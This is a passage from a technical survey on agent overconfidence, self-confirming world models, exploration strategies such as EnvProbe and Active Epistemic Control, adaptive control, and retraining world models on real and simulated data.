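In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can predict if they will succeed. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. Hidden tests determined whether each attempt succeeded. Separate agents built on the same models estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after it ended. These estimating agents could read the code but not run it.

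The table gives the average estimates. The number in brackets is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Review after | Review asking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
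| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models greatly overestimated their chances of success. Gemini succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but in its reviews after the work it estimated a 77% chance of success on average. Those estimates had an average Brier score of 0.65 (lower is better), while assigning every task a 22% chance would have scored 0.17.

The estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the later reviews did, although the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. It first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of an option. The reviewer saw a tidy solution and gave it 82%, but the solution failed. With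 only 100 tasks, however, the differences could be due to chance. For GPT, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The early estimates also weren't always better calibrated, since Gemini's averaged 99%.

Estimates of the chance of success usually fell as the work went on, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its real success rate.

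Asking reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident. In one case, a standard reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of working, but the change failed. A reviewer asked to look for bugs had noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the change a 25% chance. These reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for standard reviews.

For GPT, the request to find bugs lowered estimates by about the same amount for successes (11 points) and failures (12 points), so it made the reviewer more pessimistic without making it better at spotting failures. Platt scaling of the standard reviews reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and observed success) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding reviews. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for failures than for successes, which suggests the reviewers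 were finding real faults, but these differences could be due to chance.

Training on actual outcomes can reduce overconfidence further. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on simulated household tasks. At every step, the model output a probability that it would eventually succeed. Training rewarded completed tasks and estimates with a good Brier score. The model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

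Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have had almost no calibration error. But the trained agent also became better at telling successes from failures: its AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

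Hathidara then compared different attempts at the same task and found that training had not clearly improved the agent's ability to tell which ones were going badly. The agent had learned only which tasks it was likely to fail. In a second set of text-based tasks, training did help it distinguish between attempts during the first few steps, but the benefit disappeared over the full length of the task.

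## Gathering observations that could prove the model wrong

Recalibration doesn't help an agent learn about actions it has stopped taking. More data from the same behaviour will make the agent more certain without testing what it believes about the alternatives. To find out whether its model is wrong, it has to take an action for which its model and a rival model predict different results.

### What makes an action a useful test

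The overconfident agent from the returns-to-effort example has settled at an effort of √2, or about 1.41, and believes that the return on effort is also √2. If it tries a different effort *a*, the gap between its real mean output and the output it predicts is

gap(a) = 2(1 + a) − √2(2 + a) = (2 − √2)(a − √2)

The gap is zero at the settled effort, so even a million more trials there would reveal nothing.

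Suppose a tester has the agent work at another effort for *n* trials and compares the average output with the prediction. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The noise in Esponda and Pouzo's example has a variance of 1, so the average of *n* trials has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The test therefore needs

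n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / gap² ≈ 7.85 / gap²

trials. If the model is right, the average lands more than 1.96 standard deviations from the prediction only 5% of the time. The extra 0.84 makes the gap large enough for 80% of averages to pass that threshold.

| Effort tried | Gap | Trials needed | Change in payoff the agent expects, per trial | Real change in payoff, per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.83 | 12 | −1.00 | −1.83 |
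| 1 | −0.24 | 134 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 1.41 | 0 | no number is enough | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 67 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 10 | −1.26 | −0.33 |

Testing an effort further from the settled one takes fewer trials, but the agent expects to lose more on each. The expected loss per trial rises with the square of the distance and the number of trials falls with the same square, so the agent expects to lose about 11.4 in total whichever effort it tests. In reality, 67 trials at effort 2 would earn it about 11.5 more than usual, while 12 trials at effort 0 would lose it about 22.

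The agent believes only one return is possible, so it expects any trial to confirm that return and has no reason of its own to run either test, however patient it is. The rival model that makes a test worthwhile has to come from another source, such as an operator, a fixed rule or a second model.

Detecting the error also doesn't correct it if the agent keeps assuming that its ability is 2. If the agent estimates ability as well as the return, the average outputs at two effort levels are enough to correct the error. Average outputs of 4.83 at effort 1.41 and 6.00 at effort 2 lie on a line that equals 2 at zero effort and rises by 2 for each unit of effort, which gives a return of 2 and an ability of 1.

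### Sellers who stop experimenting

An agent can stop testing too early even when its model class contains the truth. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) compares a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product to a gambler with two slot machines with unknown odds. It shows that a seller who experiments optimally may still never find out which price is better.

Experiments cost money now and pay off later. Suppose a seller earns £50 a day at the usual price. Another price would earn either £60 or £40, and one day of sales would show which. The seller values money a day later at 90% of money today, so gaining £10 every day from now on is worth £100. If *q* is the chance that the other price is better, trying it has an expected benefit of 100q and an expected cost of 10(1 − q). It is worth trying only if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A seller who puts the chance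 at 8% is right not to try, but in 8% of such cases the other price is better and the seller misses out on an extra £10 a day forever. When sales are noisy, a seller who starts above the threshold can fall below it after a few bad days.

Rothschild's seller had a fixed list of prices, but McLennan showed in 1984 that learning can also stop early when the seller can choose any price in a range. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a simpler seller, who always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer, given current beliefs. In one example, the probability that a customer buys at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second.

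The two curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale. Harrison and colleagues call such a price uninformative, because neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's belief. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of two thirds, the price that maximises expected revenue is exactly 1. The seller then charges every customer 1, stays two-thirds sure of the second curve forever, and loses 6% or 8% of the achievable revenue, depending on which curve is true.

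A seller learns very little from prices close to the crossing. If the second curve is true, reaching odds of 100 to 1 in its favour takes about 44 customers at a price of 1.33 but about 2,500 at a price of 1.05. Harrison and colleagues proved that a seller learns the truth exponentially fast by only charging prices at which the two predictions differ by at least some fixed amount. They also modified the simple policy in two ways that keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, no matter how many customers arrive. But their seller knows that one of two curves is true and can work out in advance which prices are uninformative. An agent with a misspecified model may not know where its predictions differ from the truth.

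### Feedback that hides the parameters

Control engineers met the same problem in adaptive controllers, which learn while they operate. Such a controller typically fits the most likely model to its data, acts as if that model were true, and then refits, an approach called certainty equivalence. According to *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mandl proved in 1974 that this controller finds the true model if every pair of candidate models makes different predictions for every action in every state. Even a choice between two slot machines violates this condition, because models that differ only about the second machine make the same predictions about the first.

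Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, worked out what happens without the condition, for a controller with finitely many candidate models. The estimate still converges, but only to a model that is right about the controller's own behaviour. If p_∞ is the final model, π_∞ the final policy and p* the truth, then

p_∞(s′ | s, π_∞(s)) = p*(s′ | s, π_∞(s))

for every state *s* and next state *s′*. The equation covers only the action that the policy takes in each state. It describes a self-confirming model, several years before economists gave the idea that name.

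A simple example shows how feedback hides a parameter. Let *x* be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and let *u* be the heating adjustment, with

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + b·u_t + noise

Suppose *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.5 and the controller always sets u = −x. The difference then shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each step, apart from noise. The data fit equally well if *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0, which would mean the heater does nothing. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) points out that, for systems with many variables, observing the state under linear feedback identifies only the combined effect of the system and the controller.

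Adding small random changes to *u* solves the problem. If the controller sets u = −x + η, where η is a random value it records, the next difference is 0.4x + 0.5η plus noise. The response to η shows that *b* is 0.5, so *a* must be 0.9.

#### Persistent excitation

Engineers say that data are persistently exciting if they keep carrying information about every parameter. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) states this formally. If *f* is the predicted next state and *Df* measures how much that prediction changes with each parameter, there must be some μ > 0 such that

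E[ (1/T) Σ_t Df(x_t, u_t)ᵀ Df(x_t, u_t) ] ≥ μI

where *I* is the identity matrix. In the room example, the prediction changes by *x* per unit of *a* and by *u* per unit of *b*. When u = −x, raising both parameters by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data carry no information in that direction. If the controller knew *b* in advance, the same data would be enough to find *a*. For linear systems with both parts unknown, the best controller generally fails the condition.

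Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, connect this to the cost of acting on a learned model. For a single unknown parameter, the extra cost is at least roughly proportional to

H / (N · FI)

where *N* is the number of recorded runs, *FI* is the information each run carries about the parameter, and *H* measures how much an error in it harms control. If *FI* is zero and *H* is not, no number of runs will remove the extra cost. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which a near-optimal policy produces exactly this result. The formula also shows where to direct a test. Information about a parameter with a small *H* is of little use, however easy it is to get.

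Random probing can't always make up for a poor sensor. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a sensor reports a mixture of two hidden quantities, and the probing consists of adding noise to the controls. Noise of size 1 raises the information by about 10%, noise of size 10 raises it about tenfold, and noise of size 100 raises it about 950-fold. But as the sensor gives more weight to one of the quantities, the information falls towards zero at every noise level. Moving the sensor may then be more practical than adding more noise.

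Constantly adding noise to probe a system worsens a controller's performance, so engineers usually reduce the noise over time. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Adaptive Control of Linear Stochastic Systems with Quadratic Cost Function*, proved that suitably shrinking noise lets a linear controller learn what it needs and still reach the best long-run average performance. Even so, *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) shows that when the best policy is uninformative, under some further conditions, the total loss from learning must grow faster than the logarithm of time.

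#### Favouring models that promise more

Another remedy changes the model and leaves the actions alone. A self-confirming model is right about what its own policy earns, so it never promises more than the best policy would really earn. It may well promise less. In 1982, Kumar and Becker proposed correcting for this by picking the model *p* that maximises

α(t) · J*(p) + average log-likelihood of the data under p

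where J*(p) is the best reward achievable if *p* is true. The weight α(t) must shrink to zero, but more slowly than 1/t; for example, it could be 1/√t. Under their assumptions, the controller then learns the true model and a best policy.

While a central bank that fears an attack on a currency peg lets its currency float, its data fit a 10% risk of attack as well as a 90% risk. Even a tiny preference for promising models will make it choose 10%, try the peg and find out the actual risk. The same preference wouldn't help the overconfident agent, because a preference can't add a model that the class leaves out. That agent's data fit a return of √2 better than any other value, and a preference that shrinks to zero eventually becomes too small to outweigh a better fit.

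In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) argue that modern agents such as DreamerV3 have the same weakness as the early controllers, because these agents fit a model to past data and then train a policy inside it. The researchers added a term to the model's training that makes imagined transitions more likely if they lead to higher rewards than expected. On the Atari100K benchmark, the average score rose from 97% to 153% of human performance. The gains were large in some games with rare rewards. In Private Eye, the new agent earned nearly twice as much as the original after 40 million steps, although in Montezuma's Revenge it only matched the original. These results measure rewards, but a model trained to be optimistic gives biased forecasts, so an operator who also wants calibrated probabilities would need to correct the forecasts or train a separate model.

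### Exploration driven by disagreement

Random noise tests everything a little. An agent with several models can instead look for actions whose results they disagree about. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, score an action *a* in state *s* by

u(s, a) = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. They show that this score equals the expected information gain, which is the average KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about the models after the action and its beliefs before.

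Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that a door will open and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each prediction has an entropy of about 0.33. The score is the difference, 0.37. If both models give 50%, the average and each prediction all have an entropy of 0.69, so the score is zero. The agent will try the door in the first case and ignore it in the second. An agent that looked for large prediction errors would keep returning to a coin toss, which it can never learn to predict.

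Shyam and colleagues built an agent that uses its models to plan how to reach states where the models disagree. They tested it on a chain of 50 states in which "left" and "right" had swapped effects in about half the states. The agent tried every possible transition within about 15 episodes, while two established methods had tried 40% of them after 60 episodes. Those methods also had to earn rewards as they explored, which may explain part of the difference. When the researchers made one end of the chain random, the agent slowed down but still explored the transitions.

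Later work applied the idea to larger problems. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) used a simpler score, the variance of the models' predictions, and trained each model on a different random sample of the data to keep them from becoming identical. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which looks for disagreement in imagined futures. This lets the agent plan a route to an unfamiliar place several steps away, which it couldn't do if it scored only what it had already seen. *InDRiVE* (2025) used disagreement to train a driving model before giving it any task. Hansen and Wang's curiosity method, which came close to expert data with 50 recordings per task, is similar but uses a single model's round-trip residual instead of disagreement.

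All these methods miss errors that the models share. For example, on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, an alarm based on disagreement went off in only 2% of runs, though it was set to go off in 5% of normal runs. The change in lighting did raise disagreement, so an explorer guided by this signal would probably spend its time on the lighting. Friction never varied in the original room, so exploring it better wouldn't have helped unless someone had also changed the floor.

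Before anyone relies on a model's uncertainty, Khan and Šiljak recommend a quick check of whether the model's inputs can reveal the quantity in question. In their experiment, a small classifier using the same features as the predictors could often distinguish the slippery floor from the normal one. It ranked a slippery case above a normal one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the features did contain information about the floor.

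### EnvProbe: choosing which belief to check

A language-model agent can ask a narrower question than a robot can, such as whether a tool is still available or a door is still open. Song and Cai's system, called EnvProbe, decides when to spend a step on such a question. The agent stores its beliefs in separate fields, and a probe replaces one field with its true value. At each step, EnvProbe works as follows:

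1. The agent proposes its next task action.
2. EnvProbe gives every field a score, which is the sum of four numbers between 0 and 1.
3. If the highest score passes a threshold and the agent still has probes left in its budget, it probes that field instead of acting.
4. The agent corrects the field and plans again. If it didn't probe, it carries out the proposed action and updates its beliefs from the result.

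Two of the four numbers come from the structure of the task: the field's importance relative to the most important field, and how directly the proposed action depends on the field. The other two come from the agent: its estimate of how long ago it last checked the field, which reaches the maximum after ten steps, and its uncertainty, which is one minus its stated confidence.

Suppose an agent is about to use a search tool. The field "tool is available" might score 1 for importance, 1 for dependence, 0.3 for age and 0.1 for uncertainty, for a total of 2.4. A field about a distant door might score 0.2, 0, 1 and 0.6, for a total of 1.8. EnvProbe checks the tool even though the agent is 90% sure it is available, whereas an agent guided only by its own uncertainty would check the door.

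An agent that checks only the beliefs it doubts will miss any false belief it is confident of. Song and Cai describe this limitation with a simple bound. If the agent holds ten false beliefs and is confident of six, it can find at most four of the errors. This is a serious limitation because language-model agents tend to be overconfident.

#### Results with GPT-4o mini

Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in three simulated environments. One was procedural, with tools that depend on each other and change state. The other two were spatial, with moving objects, locks and changing routes. The main measure was the share of fields that were correct at the end.

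| Tasks | EnvProbe | Probing at regular intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 0.431 | 0.313 |
| Spatial | 0.341 | 0.303 |

Song and Cai describe the results as an improvement over agents that don't probe, but the agents in this comparison probed on a fixed schedule. They give only one figure for an agent without probes, 0.387 on spatial tasks, which is higher than EnvProbe's 0.341. The two numbers may not be comparable, because the rows of results seem to use different subsets of the runs. For example, the method that follows the agent's own uncertainty scores 0.352 on spatial tasks in one row and 0.303 in the next. Within a single row, the agent without probes beat the uncertainty method by 0.387 to 0.352. The experiments therefore support choosing probes by the structure of the task instead of on a fixed schedule, but they don't show that probing is better than not probing.

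The results of removing each part of the score separately also favour structure. On procedural tasks, the accuracy of the agent's beliefs fell from 0.431 to 0.271 without importance and to 0.310 without dependence, but only to 0.405 without age. Leaving out the agent's stated uncertainty raised accuracy to 0.488 but reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 20.5% to 8.2%.

Song and Cai attribute the drop in completed tasks to the steps that probes use up. That would require the agent to have probed more, which isn't obvious. Removing a term can only lower a field's score, so fewer fields would pass the same threshold.

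Another result makes the procedural gain hard to interpret. On spatial tasks, 73.5% of EnvProbe's probes corrected a false belief, compared with 55.0% of random probes. On procedural tasks, the figures were 0% and 29.4%. Song and Cai attribute this to fields that had no values yet and to limits of their scoring. If the 0% figure is right, EnvProbe's probes can't have raised accuracy on those tasks by correcting false beliefs. Accuracy may have risen because tools change state when the agent acts, so an agent that spends more steps looking has fewer changes to track.

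### Active Epistemic Control: acting only on checked facts

EnvProbe chooses what to check, but the agent still acts on the beliefs it hasn't checked. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) limits how an agent can use those unchecked beliefs. The system stores grounded facts, which come from observations, separately from predictions. It can use a prediction to rule out a candidate plan, but it can approve a plan only on the basis of grounded facts.

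Suppose an agent has to cool an apple and put it in a microwave. A language model proposes several plans and lists what each one requires, for example that the apple is on the table. For each requirement that the agent hasn't settled, a predictor estimates the probability that it holds and how uncertain that estimate is. If the probability is close to 50% or the uncertainty is high, the agent goes and looks. Otherwise it records the prediction and drops any plan that requires the opposite. The predictor's input contains only grounded facts, so earlier predictions can't be used as evidence for later ones.

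Before the agent commits to a plan, a verifier checks that every requirement is a grounded fact or follows from grounded facts. Qu proved that if the verifier is sound and the initial facts are right, then

P(the plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p)

where ε(p) is the chance that the recorded value of fact *p* is wrong, and the sum covers every fact the agent has added since it started. With five added facts and a 1% chance of error in each, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 95%. Errors in the predictions don't appear in the formula.

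Wrong predictions can still do harm by ruling out the only good plan. The agent also doesn't return to a requirement after recording a prediction for it, so a plan that needs that requirement can pass the verifier only if another observation or an inference happens to establish it. Grounded facts can go out of date too. If a coding agent read the shop's free-shipping threshold before it changed, the old value would be on its list of grounded facts, and the verifier would accept it. The formula covers this case only if ε includes the chance that the fact has changed since the agent looked.

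On ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks, the system completed 98.7%, against 98.3% for the best earlier agent, a difference of less than one task. The ablations are more informative. Without the verifier, the failure rate rose from 2% to 9%, and the number of times the agent had to replan rose from 3 to 6. When Qu removed the rule for choosing between looking and predicting, the failure rate rose only to 4%. The system also learned from its failures over repeated rounds, which raised its success rate from 88% to about 98%, so the verifier doesn't account for the whole score.

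On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the system scored 58.6 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 54.8 for an agent that relied on predictions without checking them. On familiar tasks the gap was only 1.2 points. This fits the idea that checking matters most where predictions are least reliable, although the two agents also differ in other ways.

### Costs and dangers of testing

Every probe uses a step that the agent could have spent on its task. Song and Cai give a bound for this. If an episode has *H* steps, the agent uses *P* of them for probes, the task needs *K* effective actions, and each action is effective with a probability of at most η, then

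P(success) ≤ η(H − P) / K

Suppose an episode has 20 steps, the task needs 8 effective actions, and actions work at most half the time (η = 0.5). If the agent uses 8 steps for probes, its chance of success is at most 75%, and if it uses 12, at most 50%. Probes can still be worthwhile if they raise η, because an agent that knows which tools work wastes fewer actions. A probe that couldn't change the agent's next actions only uses up a step.

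A test can also change the situation it checks. Song and Cai's probes read a value without affecting anything, but in Qu's system, looking for an object may take several steps and involve opening a container. The system therefore records everything it observes after a query, not just the answer, which keeps the facts up to date but doesn't undo the action.

Warnings based on prediction error come too late for dangerous tests because, as Khan and Šiljak note, an agent can compare a prediction with the outcome only after it has acted. For example, if a robot wrongly predicts that a glass shelf can hold a heavy box and tests this by putting the box on it, the robot will detect the error only after the shelf has broken.

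Smaller tests are safer, but they need more trials. If the overconfident agent tests at half the distance from its usual effort, it needs four times as many trials. If the harm from each trial grows with the square of the distance, the total harm stays the same. If it grows faster, many small tests do less harm than a few large ones. Small tests don't help much when the danger starts suddenly. For example, a shelf that holds ten light boxes without bending may still break under a heavy one.

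An agent can often test an action without performing it on the real target. Before running a script that deletes old records, a coding agent can try it on a copy of the database or list the records it would delete. Unlike a simulation inside the agent's own world model, a test on a copy gives an external measurement, but the result carries over only if the copy behaves like the original. The central bank has no copy of its economy, but it can look at what happened to other countries that pegged their currencies. Its estimate of the risk will then depend on how similar it thinks those countries are to its own.

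## Retraining on real and simulated data

When a world model fails a test, its developers can refit its parameters to the new data or enlarge the model class. Refitting usually takes less work, but it can't remove an error that every model in the class shares.

### Refitting the model or enlarging its class

Suppose an operator makes the overconfident agent from the effort example spend half its trials at zero effort and the other half at its usual effort of √2. The agent still assumes that its ability is 2, when it is really 1. It refits only the return, θ, by least squares:

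θ = (2 × 2 + 3.41 × 4.83) / (2² + 3.41²) ≈ 1.31

In each product on top, the first number is the assumed ability plus the effort, and the second is the real average output.

| Effort | Real mean output | Prediction with ability fixed at 2 | Error | Prediction with ability estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.62 | 0.62 too high | 2.00 |
| 1.41 | 4.83 | 4.47 | 0.36 too low | 4.83 |
| 2 (not in the data) | 6.00 | 5.23 | 0.77 too low | 6.00 |

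Another thousand trials at each level would still leave the predictions 0.62 too high at zero effort and 0.36 too low at √2, whereas errors caused by noise would shrink. Such a persistent pattern suggests that the model class is wrong. About 16 trials at each level give an 80% chance of detecting the pattern, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Refitting also makes the agent's decision worse. The agent now believes that the return is 1.31, so it chooses an effort of 1.31 and earns 3.76 per period on average, down from 3.83 before it had the new data. The best effort would earn 4. The data now cover more of the possible efforts, but the agent can account for them only by lowering its estimate of the return further.

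If the agent estimates ability as well as the return, it recovers the true values, an ability of 1 and a return of 2, but only because the data include two levels of effort. If all the data came from an effort of √2, the agent could not distinguish these values from an ability of 0 and a return of 3.41, because both pairs predict the same output.

Persistent errors can have other causes, such as a sensor that always reads high or a change in the world between two batches of data. A larger class of models can also fit chance patterns in the data. Developers can check for this by testing the enlarged model on an action that wasn't used to fit it. For example, at an effort of 3, the model with a free ability correctly predicts an output of 8, while the model with a fixed ability predicts 6.54.

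### How far better coverage can go

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination in world models is mainly a problem of data coverage, so developers should change the training data before they change the architecture. Several experiments support this view. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 50 clips of a robot arm handling an object, 20 of which ended in failure, and replayed the recorded actions in a video simulator of the arm. A simulator fine-tuned on expert demonstrations predicted success in 11 of the 20 failures. After further training on the robot's own attempts, including many failed ones, it predicted success in only one. Its false predictions of failure rose slightly, from 2 to 4 of the 30 successful clips.

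The encoder in Hansen and Wang's own simulator reconstructed unfamiliar tasks badly. An encoder from the video model Wan 2.1, trained on far more varied data, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

But new data can help only if training can change the part of the model that is wrong. Hansen and Wang added 50 recordings of random actions for each unfamiliar task and retrained the dynamics network with the encoder and decoder frozen. The simulator's rollouts barely improved, and their squared pixel error remained about 13 times as high as the error from repeating the last frame. When they also retrained the encoder and decoder on the same recordings, the error fell to about 46% below that of repeating the last frame.

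Freezing the encoder restricts the model class by ruling out every model that could represent the new scenes. Hansen and Wang removed this restriction without changing the architecture, which supports their practical advice. Still, the same data had almost no effect until they removed the restriction.

What developers train a model to predict also matters. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a video simulator on successful robot runs and on near misses, in which a small error made the robot fail. They measured how often the simulated outcome matched the real one.

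| Version of the simulator | A simulated task | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 92% | 90% |
| Without near misses in the data | 60% | 54% |
| Without training to predict success | 68% | 80% |

Leaving out the near misses reduced the simulator's accuracy the most, as expected on the coverage view. But its accuracy on the simulated task also fell sharply when it was trained on all the data without having to predict success or failure.

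For a large neural network, poor coverage is a sensible first explanation to consider, because the network can represent a wide range of processes. It is less likely when the model contains a fixed assumption, such as the agent's belief about its ability, or when its inputs leave out information needed for its predictions. A useful check is to test the model on its own training data. If errors remain there after long training, more data of the same kind probably won't remove them.

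### Data from the policy's own states

A model needs to be accurate in the situations that a policy planned with it leads to, but developers can't know what those are until they have the policy. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) illustrates the problem with a helicopter. A model fitted to an expert's flights is accurate near the expert's path, but a controller planned with that model soon drifts off the path into states where the model is inaccurate.

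They proved a bound on how much the new policy can cost compared with any other policy:

extra cost ≤ planning error + ½ (c_new + c_other) · H · ε

Here ε is the model's average error on its training data, and *H* converts errors in single steps into errors in total cost. The factor c_new is the largest ratio, over all state–action pairs, of how often the new policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the training data. c_other is the same ratio for the other policy. If the new policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data, c_new is at least 100, so a small training error allows a large loss. Model exploitation also tends to make c_new large, since the model is most likely to underestimate costs where data are scarce.

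Ross and Bagnell's remedy, a version of an algorithm called DAgger, repeats four steps:

1. Plan a policy with the current model.
2. Collect half of the new data by running that policy in the real system.
3. Collect the other half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's flights.
4. Refit the model to all the data so far.

With this procedure, c_new disappears from the bound but c_other remains, so the agent isn't guaranteed to match a good policy that visits places the exploration data leave out. The guarantee applies to the best policy the procedure finds, which isn't necessarily the last one.

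The result also helps decide whether to refit the model or enlarge the model class. If the planner works well, the procedure either finds a good policy or shows that no model in the class fits the combined data. In the second case, Ross and Bagnell write, "we need a better model class".

Keeping half the data for exploration prevents the policy's own data from outweighing the rest. In the effort example, if only one trial in a hundred is at zero effort, the refitted return is 1.413 and the average squared misfit is 0.007, compared with 0.26 when the trials are evenly split. The prediction at zero effort is still 0.83 too high, but this error hardly affects the fit because so few trials are at zero effort.

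In tests on a simulated helicopter, the procedure learned to hover and to fly a difficult circling manoeuvre with every source of exploration data that Ross and Bagnell tried. Fitting a model once to a fixed data set was much less reliable, and in hovering it worked with only one of the three sources. An earlier method that used expert flights only in the first round improved at first and then stopped. In one test, the controls took effect after a delay that no model in the class could represent, but the procedure still found a good policy.

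Language-model agents need fresh data for the same reason. *ObsSpec* (2026) describes a small world model that predicts the output of an agent's tools, so the agent spends less time waiting for them. As the agent improved with training, it called its tools differently. A world model frozen after step 100 was 4.8 percentage points less accurate at step 200 than one that kept training alongside the agent, and 9.1 points less accurate at step 500.

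### Updating the model and the policy together

Several recent systems alternate between using real runs to improve the world model and using the world model to help improve the policy. In each round of *VLAW*, a robot arm made 50 real attempts at each of five kinds of task, such as scooping peanuts and drawing a circle. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the world model on these attempts and used it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task. A separate model judged which of these had succeeded, and the policy then trained on the successful real and imagined attempts. After two rounds, the success rate had risen by 39.2 percentage points. Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 points of this to the imagined attempts.

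*World-VLA-Loop* describes a policy that went wrong after a single round. The robot had to push a cube into a dustpan, but the policy learned to move the gripper in front of the cube. The simulator wrongly rewarded this because its data contained too few such movements. Liu and colleagues ran the policy on the real robot, added the recordings to the simulator's training data and trained a new policy from the original starting point. The new policy pushed the cube more precisely.

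The robot succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts at placing a cup before any training in the simulator, 11 after one round and 15 after two. For pushing the cube, it succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts before training, 12 after one round and 16 after two. The overall improvement is large, but the second round added only four successes per task, which could be due to chance.

A more direct test is to run the same loop with the simulator frozen, as Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Rollback*. Their system uses the fact that a simulator, unlike a real robot, can return to an earlier moment. It takes a real attempt, goes back to a point partway through, tries other actions in the simulator and trains the policy on how they compare. One robot kept making real attempts throughout, and its recordings kept updating the simulator.

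| Task | Simulator frozen | Simulator updated |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a ball into a bucket | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Removing blocks from a tower | 64.7% | 69.3% |

The robot landed 25.6% of its tosses at the start, and training with the frozen simulator produced almost no improvement. With updates to the simulator, the robot surpassed the human average of 31.5% within eight hours. On the block task, the difference is about 7 successes in 150 attempts and may be due to chance.

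Luo and colleagues also compared the two simulators on 64 real attempts at tabletop curling. The updated simulator's pixel error was about a third lower, but it had been trained on those attempts. The comparison therefore shows that the simulator learned from them, but doesn't show how well it would predict new ones.

An agent can also correct its predictions without retraining. WorldEvolver, the system by Zhang and colleagues that withholds doubtful predictions, also records what happened after each action. When a prediction is wrong, a language model writes a rule to prevent the same mistake, and later observations raise or lower the rule's score. In simulated household tasks, this raised the share of Gemma-4-26B-A4B's predictions that exactly matched the environment's text from 3.6% to 52.9%. Part of the gain probably came from learning the wording of the environment's messages, since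 a measure of similarity in meaning rose only from 68 to 80.

Better predictions had a much smaller effect on the agents' success. Gemma's success rate rose by 1.5 to 7.8 percentage points in the four settings tested. GPT-5.4-mini did better with a world model than without one in two settings and worse in the other two. Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong forecast affects the final result only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct.

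Other researchers train text-based world models together with the agents that use them. *CoMAP* (2026) trains the model on transitions the agent has carried out. One copy of the model is given the real next state and serves as the teacher for another copy that must predict it. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) warns that such joint training can be unstable and that there is little evidence for it beyond web agents. Keeping a free-form text simulator accurate while an agent explores unfamiliar situations remains an open problem.

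### Models trained on their own output

These loops generate a lot of simulated data, and a model can deteriorate if it trains on its own output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The decline was much milder when they kept 10% of the original data in each generation's training set.

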